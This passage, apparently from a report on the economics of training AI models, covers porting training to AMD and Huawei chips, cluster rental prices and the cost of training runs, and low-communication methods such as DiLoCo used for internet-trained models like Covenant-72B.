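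The leading companies also guard their working methods. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material may concern research methods more than training code.

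### What the weights leave out

Someone who has a model's weights (its trained parameters) and the code that defines its layers can run or fine-tune the model, but needs several more things to retrain it fully.

| Missing item | What it is for | How a holder of the weights could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer state | Continuing the original run smoothly | Build up new averages early in the next run |
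| Training data | Supplying trillions of tokens | Collect public text, without the developer's private or licensed data |
| Recipe | Setting the data mixture, learning rate and batch size at each stage | Adapt a published recipe and test it on small models |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Providing tasks and programs that score attempts | Write new tasks and graders |
| Internal code | Making the run fast and reliable | Adapt an open framework |

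The optimizer state is large but the easiest to replace. In Zyphra's checkpoints, the weights take up only a seventh to a fifth of the space, depending on the optimizer. The optimizer's running averages mainly reflect recent updates, so a new run can rebuild them quickly.

The training recipe is harder to reconstruct from the weights. Zyphra trained ZAYA1 on 8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, then on 4 trillion with much more code and mathematics. A later stage of 1 trillion added long documents and worked reasoning. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, fell from 0.0006 to 0.0002 over the first two stages and ended at 0.000007. Zyphra also raised the batch size from 16 million to 30 million tokens. A published recipe like this saves a newcomer many experiments, although the best settings depend on the model and optimizer.

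Reinforcement-learning environments are easiest to build for tasks whose answers a program can check. This has helped reinforcement learning improve models at coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Tasks with no clear answer, such as choosing a research direction, are harder to score.

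Starting from existing weights avoids much of this work. Chen and colleagues at Huawei took DeepSeek-V3's weights, added a component that processes images and trained all the parameters on about 92 billion tokens, 0.6% of the data DeepSeek used for pre-training. The resulting model was competitive with other models that handle images, but most of its language ability came from DeepSeek's original run.

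### Why code does not move easily between chips

AMD supplies tools that translate CUDA code into its own equivalent, called HIP. The translated program usually works but may run slowly because the original suits a different chip. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples from Meta's work with AMD.

Nvidia GPUs run threads, the small parallel parts of a program, in groups of 32. AMD's data-centre GPUs run them in groups of 64, so a kernel written for 32 can leave part of the chip idle. Recent Nvidia chips have special circuits for fetching data in advance. Kernels on those chips work well with four to seven stages of loading and calculation in progress at once, while kernels on AMD chips work best with about two.

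A kernel's speed also depends on the chip's layout. AMD's MI350X has eight compute dies, each with its own cache. If thousands of threads try to update the same number, the dies must keep coordinating, and the kernel can run over ten times slower than on Nvidia's B200. Meta's engineers fixed one such kernel by having each block of threads add up its results first, then make a single update.

Communication code also depends on how the manufacturer connects the chips. In an eight-chip Nvidia node, any two GPUs can exchange data at full NVLink speed. AMD instead gives each pair of GPUs its own link. On the MI300X nodes that Zyphra used, the bandwidth available to each GPU in a group of n is

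(n − 1) × 64 GB a second

When all eight GPUs in a node communicate, each gets 448 GB a second, about the same as with NVLink, but when only two communicate, each gets 64 GB a second. Zyphra therefore began with the rule that any group of GPUs sharing work should span the whole node.

Developers choose the size of a model's layers to suit the chip. Zyphra found that an MI300X reached its top speed only on matrix multiplications of about 200 billion operations or more, such as multiplying two square matrices with 4,600 rows each.

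### ZAYA1 on AMD chips

Zyphra trained ZAYA1 on MI300X chips in an IBM cluster with AMD network cards. ZAYA1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 760 million of its 8.3 billion parameters for each token. It trained on at least 13 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6 × 10²² FLOP by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, roughly a fiftieth of DeepSeek-V3's total. The base model performed about as well as Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, two open models that do more arithmetic per token.

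For the port, Zyphra wrote its own kernel for normalising each layer's output because Nvidia's ran poorly after translation. It also wrote kernels for the Muon optimizer that use the symmetry of certain matrices to avoid about half the arithmetic in the most compute-intensive steps. Zyphra tested many matrix sizes to find the fastest AMD routine for each, and wrote tools to detect faulty network cards. The paper has 21 authors, of whom 14 are from Zyphra, four from IBM and three from AMD.

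Anthony and colleagues conclude that AMD's hardware and software are mature enough for competitive large-scale pre-training. The ZAYA1 run supports this for small models, but it did not involve one of the hardest parts of training large ones, sending tokens to experts on other chips. This exchange slowed the training of SK Telecom's A.X K1 most. Each MI300X has 192 GB of memory, enough for a full copy of ZAYA1, so for most of the run Zyphra needed only data parallelism, with the optimizer state divided among the chips. Zyphra also does not directly compare the run's speed with that of the same run on Nvidia chips.

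### Meta's production training on AMD

Meta's October 2026 report does make that comparison, but for recommendation models. These predict which posts or adverts a user will respond to, and most of their parameters sit in huge lookup tables. Meta trains them on tens of thousands of MI350X chips in total.

On ten production models, with the same number of chips and the same batch sizes, the MI350X averaged 101% of the B200's speed, with individual results from 82% to 130%. Meta runs the MI350X at up to 1,000 watts but limits its air-cooled B200s to 750 watts, below their usual 1,000, so this is a comparison of Meta's installations rather than of the chips at full power.

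Reaching that result took extensive changes. Meta's direct port of its code ran at as little as two-thirds of the final speed. AMD's communication library was initially half as fast as Nvidia's, and engineers brought it to within 10–15%. They also used the MI350X's larger memory, 288 GB against the B200's 180 GB, to run bigger batches and recompute less. The paper has 58 authors from Meta and AMD, so few organisations could repeat the whole effort, but others can use the improvements, which Meta has contributed to open-source projects.

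In these models, matrix multiplication still takes 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the MI350X, partly because the chip has to emulate one of Nvidia's number formats. Compiler-generated kernels for transformers, the design behind language models, are still 30% slower. The failure rate has more than halved from its peak but is still "converging toward" that of Meta's Nvidia chips.

Although the total is large, three-quarters of Meta's production recommendation jobs use 64 chips or fewer, and 99% use 128 or fewer. None of these results therefore describes a single synchronous run on tens of thousands of chips. Zhang and colleagues say they have also trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350X chips, but they give no speeds.

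### Training on Huawei's Ascend

Huawei's Ascend chips require larger software changes. Megatron and several widely used Nvidia kernel libraries cannot run directly on Ascend, according to Chen and colleagues, so Huawei built MindSpeed, a training library based on Megatron. Even small jobs need adjustments. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that further training of a 7-billion-parameter model on one eight-chip Ascend node required switching off PyTorch's compiler, which Ascend did not support.

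The largest success with published details is Huawei's own training of a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend chips, described in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025). The team first built a simulator to compare about 10,000 model designs. It chose relatively wide layers because Ascend chips are fast at arithmetic relative to their memory and network bandwidth. The engineers then separated traffic within nodes from traffic between them, overlapped both with calculation, and moved experts between chips to even out the load.

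These changes raised utilisation from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips to 30.0% on about 6,000. Huawei's larger cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second, or about 240 per chip. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training averaged about 1,540 per H800, over six times as many. The models differ, and DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, so the chips account for only part of the gap. Huawei's cluster would take 117 days to process 14.8 trillion tokens.

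DeepSeek reportedly had much less success. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips after Chinese authorities encouraged it to. DeepSeek could not complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. Slashdot, quoting The Register, lists unstable chips, slow links and immature software as the causes. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training but kept using Ascend to run models. All three accounts rest on the Financial Times report, which cites unnamed sources.

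The two outcomes are compatible because Huawei designed Pangu Ultra MoE around its own chips and could change every layer of the software, while DeepSeek was moving work from Nvidia hardware. More recently, a Huawei-led team said it had updated every parameter of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware. That was post-training, which starts from the weights of an already trained model and normally uses far less data than pre-training.

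Running a model is easier than training it, but can still be difficult on Ascend. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) reports that running two large DeepSeek models on 16 Ascend chips required 12 patches. Yu also switched off several features that would have increased speed, and restarted the system after recurring chip-level faults. Most of the patches fixed software used only for running models, so they provide little evidence about training. The chip-level faults are more relevant, because training depends on the same hardware and drivers.

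### How far software protects the leading developers

These ports support the view that experience and well-tuned code give established developers an advantage. Tuning made Meta's models up to 1.5 times as fast, raised Huawei's utilisation 1.6-fold and more than tripled the speed of A.X K1. A developer without that skill could partly compensate by using more chips or taking more time. Unstable training is a bigger obstacle, because adding chips does not help if the run cannot finish.

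Open software is weakening this protection, at least on Nvidia hardware. In Nvidia's benchmark, the open library Megatron Core trained DeepSeek-V3 at 368 trillion operations a second per H100. DeepSeek's custom code averaged about 344 trillion per H800, a chip with slower links to other chips, during the original pre-training. The benchmark spread work evenly among the model's experts, which a real run cannot guarantee. Even so, free software now performs in the same range as code that DeepSeek had to write for itself.

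Coding agents may weaken this barrier further. Zhang and colleagues write that agents have "fundamentally lowered the cost of switching from NVIDIA to AMD". At Meta, agents compile translated code, read the error messages and try fixes until it builds. They also write substitutes for missing libraries. When agents optimised dozens of production kernels, they succeeded more than 80% of the time and cut development time about tenfold. In one case, an agent cut a kernel's running time from 32 to 14 milliseconds, which made training the whole model 25% faster.

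Agents are well suited to kernel work because a short test shows whether a new version is correct and faster. Meta's experts had also written down the tuning methods for the agents to apply. The results show that agents can apply scarce expertise to many kernels, but not that they can bring up a new cluster by themselves.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. On METR's original tests, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months. The new tests add much longer tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America. Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. For example, METR staff found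 none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

In a smaller experiment, reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a fine-tuning script run faster with help from one of two Anthropic models. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This shows how quickly AI help with such work is improving. The experiment did not measure what AI could do alone, and speeding up a script is a much narrower job than operating a cluster.

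Clusters can have faults that appear only when thousands of chips work together, and each test of a possible fix can occupy expensive hardware. Zyphra's monitoring system automatically restarts runs and replaces failed nodes when it detects a known problem, but people still handle new kinds of failure. On the Solar Open cluster, finding one storage fault required measurements from several companies.

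OpenAI has published figures closer to this work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks and 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for software that runs models. Checking a run is only part of keeping it going. A run of DeepSeek-V3's size can be expected to have 20 to 100 interruptions, and if agents resolved them at the same 79% rate, they would still mishandle 4 to 21. Checkpoints would limit the damage from most of those mistakes, but an operator would need a way to notice them.

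## Renting a cluster

Cloud companies rent out accelerators in quantities from a single chip to most of a data centre. They include giants such as Amazon and Microsoft, as well as "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out GPUs.

### What is for hire

The smallest rental is one GPU for one hour. On its page *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand*, the provider Massed Compute offers single GPUs with no contract and says they take about 90 seconds to set up. A whole physical server takes one to three days.

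A customer who needs several joined nodes for a few days or weeks can reserve them for fixed dates. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells these reservations as Capacity Blocks and requires payment in advance. A server with eight H100s costs $47.76 an hour, or $5.97 per chip, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

Larger clusters usually require a contract. *The Great GPU Shortage*, an April 2026 article by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps arrange rentals, reports that contracts of six months or longer make up most of the market. Large neoclouds prefer at least a year. AI developers dominate the four- to five-year contracts, which often cover 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. These customers help design the cluster's network and storage, and some now pay more than 20% in advance.

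Contract lengths don't suit a single training run. Training DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H100s would take 47 days and cost $5.4 million at $2.35 per chip-hour, the one-year contract price in March 2026. The full year would cost $42 million. The customer would need to find other work for the chips or sublet them, which SemiAnalysis says some renters now do.

Renting a thousand chips separately does not give the customer a cluster, because the chips may be in different buildings or on different networks, and the customer cannot run new cables between them. Without fast links, the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data from one another.

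Connecting data centres is hard even for a company that owns them. SpaceX had trouble with latency and mismatched chips when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 data centre to others, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX instead rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

### Prices and supply in late 2026

There is no single market price for a chip-hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of neocloud transactions with the median of 36 advertised prices. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives prices for newer chips from the end of November. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives September prices from Ornn, a company that tracks transactions. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35%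 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a post on a Chinese investor forum, gives Ornn's prices for late November.

| Chip | Price per chip-hour | Type of price | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.35 | One-year contract | March | SemiAnalysis |
| H100 | $3.28 | Transactions (Ornn) | 7 September | 정 |
| H100 | $2.74 | Transactions (neoclouds) | Mid-October | EconoTimes |
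| H100 | $3.53 | Advertised | Mid-October | EconoTimes |
| H100 | $5.97 | AWS Capacity Block | October | IntuitionLabs |
| H200 | $6.53 | Transactions (Ornn) | Late November | SpaceX资讯 |
| B200 | $9.52 | Implied market price | 28 November | EconoTimes |
| B300 | $10.85 | Implied market price | 28 November | EconoTimes |

The October prices for the H100 may already be too low. On Ornn's index, the H200's price rose from $4.56 in early September to $6.53 in late November. If the H100's price rose in proportion, it would have reached about $4.70.

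In spring 2026, buyers who could afford a cluster often could not find one to rent. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand chips of every type were sold out. When it looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

By late November, the shortage was easing. SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026). It was also offering about 50,000 H200s, 24 times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, from early 2027 at around $5 per chip-hour, because Anthropic reportedly did not plan to renew its lease on them. The B300's price on Ornn's index had fallen 24% from its October peak.

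In November, the B200's short-term rental price was still 28% higher than in May, and the price of one-year contracts was 22% higher. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites these figures from Silicon Data, another price tracker.

The easing may also help training less than other uses. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Elon Musk as saying that rentals of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting much more expensive. Musk is a seller with an interest in high prices, but the split makes sense because many small jobs don't need fast links between nodes. A 2,048-chip training cluster is both small and tightly connected, so it is unclear whether its price was rising or falling.

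### Arcee's Trinity Large

Arcee, a San Francisco start-up with about 30 employees, trained a large model from scratch on a rented cluster. It had previously customised other companies' open models, for which 64 H100s were usually enough. Its leaders explain in *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, an Interconnects interview published when the model was released in January 2026, that they decided to build their own in July 2025.

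Arcee took "quite a while" to find a big enough cluster, according to its technology chief, Lucas Atkins, and scheduled everything else around the date it became available. Meanwhile, Arcee practised on two smaller models, each on 512 H200s. Trinity Nano, with 6 billion parameters, took just over 30 days, and Trinity Mini, with 26 billion, took about 45.

According to NVIDIA, the main cluster had 2,048 B300 GPUs, managed by Prime Intellect and connected by InfiniBand. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, uses 13 billion of them per token and trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its training therefore used about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or two-fifths of DeepSeek-V3's total. The Decoder reports that pre-training took 33 days.

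The B300 was new, and both the hardware and its software had problems. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* describes recurring GPU errors, which firmware updates gradually reduced. The data centre took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs. Early test versions of PyTorch 2.10 did not fully support the chip, and later ones ran more slowly, so the engineers searched through the releases until they found one that worked well. A newer version later made training about 5% faster. The team kept spare nodes ready and set an alarm for when three minutes passed without a completed training update.

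The first attempts at training failed for a different reason. They looked normal until around a trillion tokens, when the model began sending too many tokens to some experts and too few to others, and stopped improving. The team lowered the learning rate and tried two other adjustments, but each helped only for a while. Short of time, they then made six changes at once, including a new way of balancing the experts and a switch from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. The next run was stable to the end, but Arcee didn't have time to find out which changes mattered. Atkins said the trouble lasted about ten days. On the full cluster, that is about 490,000 chip-hours, compared with 1.62 million for 33 days of training.

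The run was also slow for such new chips. It averaged about 227 trillion useful operations per second per B300, two-thirds of what DeepSeek averaged on the older H800. Atkins acknowledged that the team was not getting the most out of the hardware. Giving up 8-bit arithmetic probably contributed to the low speed.

Arcee says it spent $20 million in total on four models over six months, including salaries, data and storage, though VentureBeat attributes that sum to the 33-day run alone. Press reports put the $20 million at about half the money Arcee had raised, while its chief executive said the company had committed 65–70% of its capital. At the B300's late-November price, the 1.62 million chip-hours alone would cost $17.6 million, so Arcee must have paid considerably less per hour. Someone repeating the project a year later at market prices would need a larger budget.

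The finished base model performed about as well as GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model released in July 2025. Arcee had chosen that target at the start, knowing that the field would advance during the six months of work. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the first release scored 63%, and a reasoning version still in training had reached about 75%. The finished reasoning model, Trinity-Large-Thinking, came later. Google reported about 92% for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. Part of the gap arose because pre-training took up most of Arcee's time on the cluster, leaving little for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Scale also matters, as Grok 4 used almost 400 times as much computation as Arcee's model.

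Prime Intellect took a cheaper route with its own INTELLECT-3, also released in November 2025, by skipping pre-training. It started from the weights of GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter open model, and used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on 512 H200s for about two months, or at most about 740,000 chip-hours.

### What a run costs

The table shows the cost of training runs of different sizes at three of the H100 rates above. The chip-hour figures assume 40% utilisation. Llama 3.1 405B is the Meta model whose memory needs were given earlier. The last two rows cover frontier training in 2026.

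| Run | H100-hours | At $2.74 | At $3.53 | At $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.3 million | $6.3 million | $8.1 million | $14 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27 million | $74 million | $95 million | $161 million |
| Upper figure for most 2026 Claude models | 70 million | $190 million | $250 million | $420 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 700 million | $1.9 billion | $2.5 billion | $4.2 billion |

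DeepSeek assumed $2 per chip-hour in its widely quoted figure of $5.6 million. The larger estimates are less realistic, because nobody could rent 700 million H100-hours without driving up prices, and a leading developer would use newer chips at negotiated prices. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4 also comes to about $2 per chip-hour.

Newer chips may do the same work for somewhat less money. In early September, a B200 cost 2.1 times as much to rent as an H100 on Ornn's index. In NVIDIA's benchmark, the closely related GB200 trained DeepSeek-V3 2.8 times as fast per chip. Arcee's experience suggests that a newcomer may not get the full speedup.

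The chip-hour total covers only the successful run. Arcee's ten bad days would cost another $5.3 million at the late-November price, and its two practice models used more than 900,000 H200-hours. Interruptions also add to the bill because the provider charges for idle chips.

Staff and data are separate costs. Thirteen people at Arcee worked on the models every day. A partner company, DatologyAI, prepared the training data, including more than 8 trillion tokens of text and code that it generated with AI models. Generating those tokens required additional computing, which the training chip-hours don't include. Fast storage for the data and checkpoints also costs extra.

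### Who can train what

The next table converts some illustrative compute budgets into training runs at $3.53 per H100-hour.

| Who might spend it | Compute budget | H100s for three months | FLOP | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 | Less than one | 2 × 10²¹ | A 2-billion-parameter model on 170 billion tokens |
| A university group or small start-up | $500,000 | 66 | 2 × 10²³ | Three times INTELLECT-1 |
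| A start-up staking much of its capital | $20 million | 2,600 | 8 × 10²⁴ | More than twice DeepSeek-V3 |
| A well-funded firm | $500 million | 66,000 | 2 × 10²⁶ | Two-fifths of Grok 4 |
| A leading developer | $2.5 billion | 330,000 | 10²⁷ | GPT-6 Astra |

An individual can avoid the network problem, because $5,000 rents one eight-chip node for about a week. A university group can train a useful small model, although in April 2026 it might have struggled to find 64 chips together. The $20 million row is optimistic for a start-up, because Arcee spent that much in total and its largest model used only about a sixth of the computation shown.

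For a firm with $500 million, the main difficulty is finding tens of thousands of chips on one network. It would probably need one of the long contracts that the leading developers compete for, and would have to sign it well before the training run.

Many states could pay for any of these runs, so chips, electricity and experienced staff limit them more than money does. Some own computers, such as the Frontier supercomputer in the United States. A site the size of Huawei's at Horinger, with computing capacity equal to 78,000 H100s, could in principle complete a run as large as Grok 4's in about six months, but only if its software were as well tuned as the best on Nvidia's chips.

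The leading developers pay far more to rent computing capacity. From December 2026, Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, according to 凤凰网, which is more than the table's estimate of the total cost of training GPT-6 Astra. After early 2027, the lease continues unless it is ended on 90 days' notice. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month under an agreement that lasts until June 2029. Developers may use much of this capacity to run models for customers, but they can also move some of it to training.

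### How access spreads

These boundaries move as training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) distinguish two consequences in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that a given capability costs less to train each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a more capable model each year, so the biggest spenders' models improve too.

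These examples of falling costs predate the current boom. Training an image classifier to a set accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of that.

The recent rise in rents has slowed the access effect. Epoch AI's estimates of algorithmic and hardware progress together imply that the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year. But that assumes computing gets cheaper, and for renters it has not. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that the median advertised price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although the mix of listings changed. For chips released between 2020 and 2023, it rose from $1.35 to $1.60. Prices for one-year B200 contracts rose between May and November at an annual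 rate of 49%. If the price of the same chip kept rising that fast, algorithms that improve threefold a year would only halve the cost of a given capability each year.

The difference affects how long a leader's advantage lasts. Grok 4's cost would take about 2.3 years to fall from $490 million to $20 million if it dropped fourfold each year, or 4.6 years if it only halved each year. The slower pace may not last, because rents can fall as well as rise. Both estimates assume that the leaders' improvements become public, but Pilz and colleagues note that some remain proprietary.

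Meanwhile, if the computation used to train frontier models kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would be 40 times as big after 2.3 years. Smaller developers would catch up only on tasks with what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, a point beyond which extra capability stops being useful. They give the example of recognising handwritten digits, which software had largely mastered by the early 2000s. In contests such as algorithmic trading, even a small lead can remain valuable.

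The same delay applies to dangerous capabilities. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to encounter most of them first, which gives those companies and governments some time to prepare before others can train similar models. They suggest using these developers' stronger models for defence, for example to detect cyberattacks. But some capabilities may favour the attacker. For instance, a model that is very good at predicting protein structures might still fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model.

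## Training across slow connections

A developer who cannot get thousands of chips on one network might instead combine smaller groups of chips over the internet. With ordinary data parallelism, in which copies of the model average their gradients at every update, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over home broadband would take about 5,000 years. Low-communication training sends much less data because each copy trains alone for many steps before it exchanges a compressed update. Developers have used it to train models with up to 72 billion parameters, but each participant in the largest run needed a data-centre node.

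### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", comes from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, designed it for groups of chips that have fast links within each group but slow links between groups. Each group holds one replica, and training proceeds in rounds:

1. All M replicas start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each replica trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary optimizer such as Adam. Replica m ends up with parameters θₘ.
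3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones. Researchers call the result, Δₘ, a pseudo-gradient, because the next step uses it like a gradient.
4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients, update the shared parameters and start the next round from there.

In symbols:

Δₘ = θ − θₘ

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M

new θ = θ − α × Δ

The outer learning rate, α, sets how far the shared model moves. If α is 1, the new model is simply the average of the replicas. DiLoCo gets better results by adding Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each update over into later rounds:

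new v = μ × v + Δ

new θ = θ − α × (Δ + μ × new v)

Here v is a running total of past pseudo-gradients, and μ is the share that carries over, often 0.9.

Exchanging updates once every H training steps, instead of after every step, cuts traffic by a factor of H. In the first tests, eight replicas of the model did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

The replicas drift apart while they train alone, because each sees different data. Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, give a limit on this drift for a simplified case:

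average squared distance between replicas ≤ 2 × η² × σ² × H

The learning rate is η, and σ² measures the noise in the gradients. Doubling the number of steps between exchanges therefore doubles the limit.

Home connections are too slow even with less frequent exchanges. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size at several sites, each holding a full copy of the model and taking 20 seconds per step. To keep the chips busy half the time, ordinary data parallelism would need links of 324 gigabits a second. DiLoCo would need 4.3 gigabits a second with exchanges every 100 steps and 1.7 with exchanges every 300, which is still 28 times the typical home upload speed.

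### Sending less in each exchange

DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but it still sends the whole model at once while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) spreads the traffic out by dividing the model into fragments and giving each its own turn. Fragment p goes out at the steps where

step number mod H = tₚ

with a different tₚ for each fragment. The chips keep training while a fragment travels and apply the result a few steps later. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a short delay barely changes the quality of the model.

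Quantisation means sending each number with fewer bits. Using 4 bits instead of 32 cuts traffic by a factor of eight. Epoch AI estimates the combined saving from streaming, infrequent exchanges and 4-bit numbers at about 100-fold.

Rounding errors can build up if replicas apply slightly different updates. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated four sites and a central hub training a tiny network over long-distance fibre. With updates rounded to 4 bits, the loss was 1.8% higher than with a perfect link after 40 rounds and 86% higher after 640. The hub had kept an exact copy of the model while the sites applied rounded updates. The extra loss disappeared when the hub applied the same rounded updates. The network had only 22,000 parameters, so the simulation is better evidence of how the problem arises than of how large it would be in a language model.

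Sparsification sends only the largest entries in the pseudo-gradient. To avoid losing the rest, each replica keeps a record of what it has not yet sent and adds it to the next round's pseudo-gradient. This is called error feedback. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a method called SparseLoCo, which combines it with quantisation:

total = β × leftover + Δₘ

sent = round(largest entries of total)

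new leftover = total − sent

The constant β, set to 0.95, makes old leftovers fade slowly. SparseLoCo divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest entries from each. Each sent entry takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 entries at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, 146 times as many.

### INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

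INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained on 1 trillion tokens in 2024, was an early large test of DiLoCo over the internet. Approved participants supplied up to 14 nodes, each with eight H100s. Each node trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging 8-bit updates with the others, so the chips were computing about 82% of the time.

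Covenant AI's Covenant-72B, from March 2026, was much larger, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion training tokens. Anyone with a node of at least eight B200 GPUs could apply to contribute, and a system built on the Bittensor blockchain rewarded useful work. Each round combined updates from up to 20 participants, with an average of 16.9. At least 70 took part over the whole run.

In each round, participants trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes. They then uploaded their compressed updates to cloud storage and downloaded everyone else's. Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds for this stage, so the chips were computing for

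20 minutes ÷ (20 minutes + 70 seconds) ≈ 94.5% of the time

This figure measures only how little time the chips spent waiting for updates, not how efficiently they computed. The batch size and timing imply that each B200 did about 530 trillion useful operations a second while training. That is more than twice what Arcee averaged on the newer B300, although Arcee's mixture-of-experts model was harder to run efficiently.

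The reported 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the stated limits on each node's connection, which are 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB. At the stated speeds, uploading it would take 143 seconds, and downloading updates from 19 other participants would take ten minutes. The reported time would make sense if the limits applied to each GPU instead of each node. If they did apply to each node, the chips would still have computed for about 60% of the time, so the method would have been slower but usable.

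Fewer participants joined the run than expected, so the team held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to extend the schedule. Late in training, the loss stopped improving until the team lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65.

The table compares the finished base model with two others trained over the internet and two trained in ordinary clusters. MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, ARC-Challenge tests school science, and HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense. The FLOP figures come from the 6 × parameters × tokens rule.

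| Model | Where trained | FLOP | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% | 44.8% | 70.3% | 63.3% |
| Psyche Consilience (40B) | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 31.1% | 63.7% | 57.0% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 56.8% | 80.6% | 75.9% |
| LLM360 K2 (65B) | Cluster | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% | 53.8% | 82.9% | 76.4% |
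| LLaMA-2-70B | Cluster | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 57.4% | 84.3% | 80.4% |

Covenant-72B is clearly the best of the three internet-trained models and roughly matches the two cluster-trained ones. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and training data have improved since then, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of slow links. After fine-tuning for conversation, Covenant-72B scored 26% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with K2's 19%, but only 64% on school-level word problems, compared with K2's 79%.

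Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but only a seventh as much as DeepSeek-V3. Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B, and GPT-6 Astra about 2,100 times as much.

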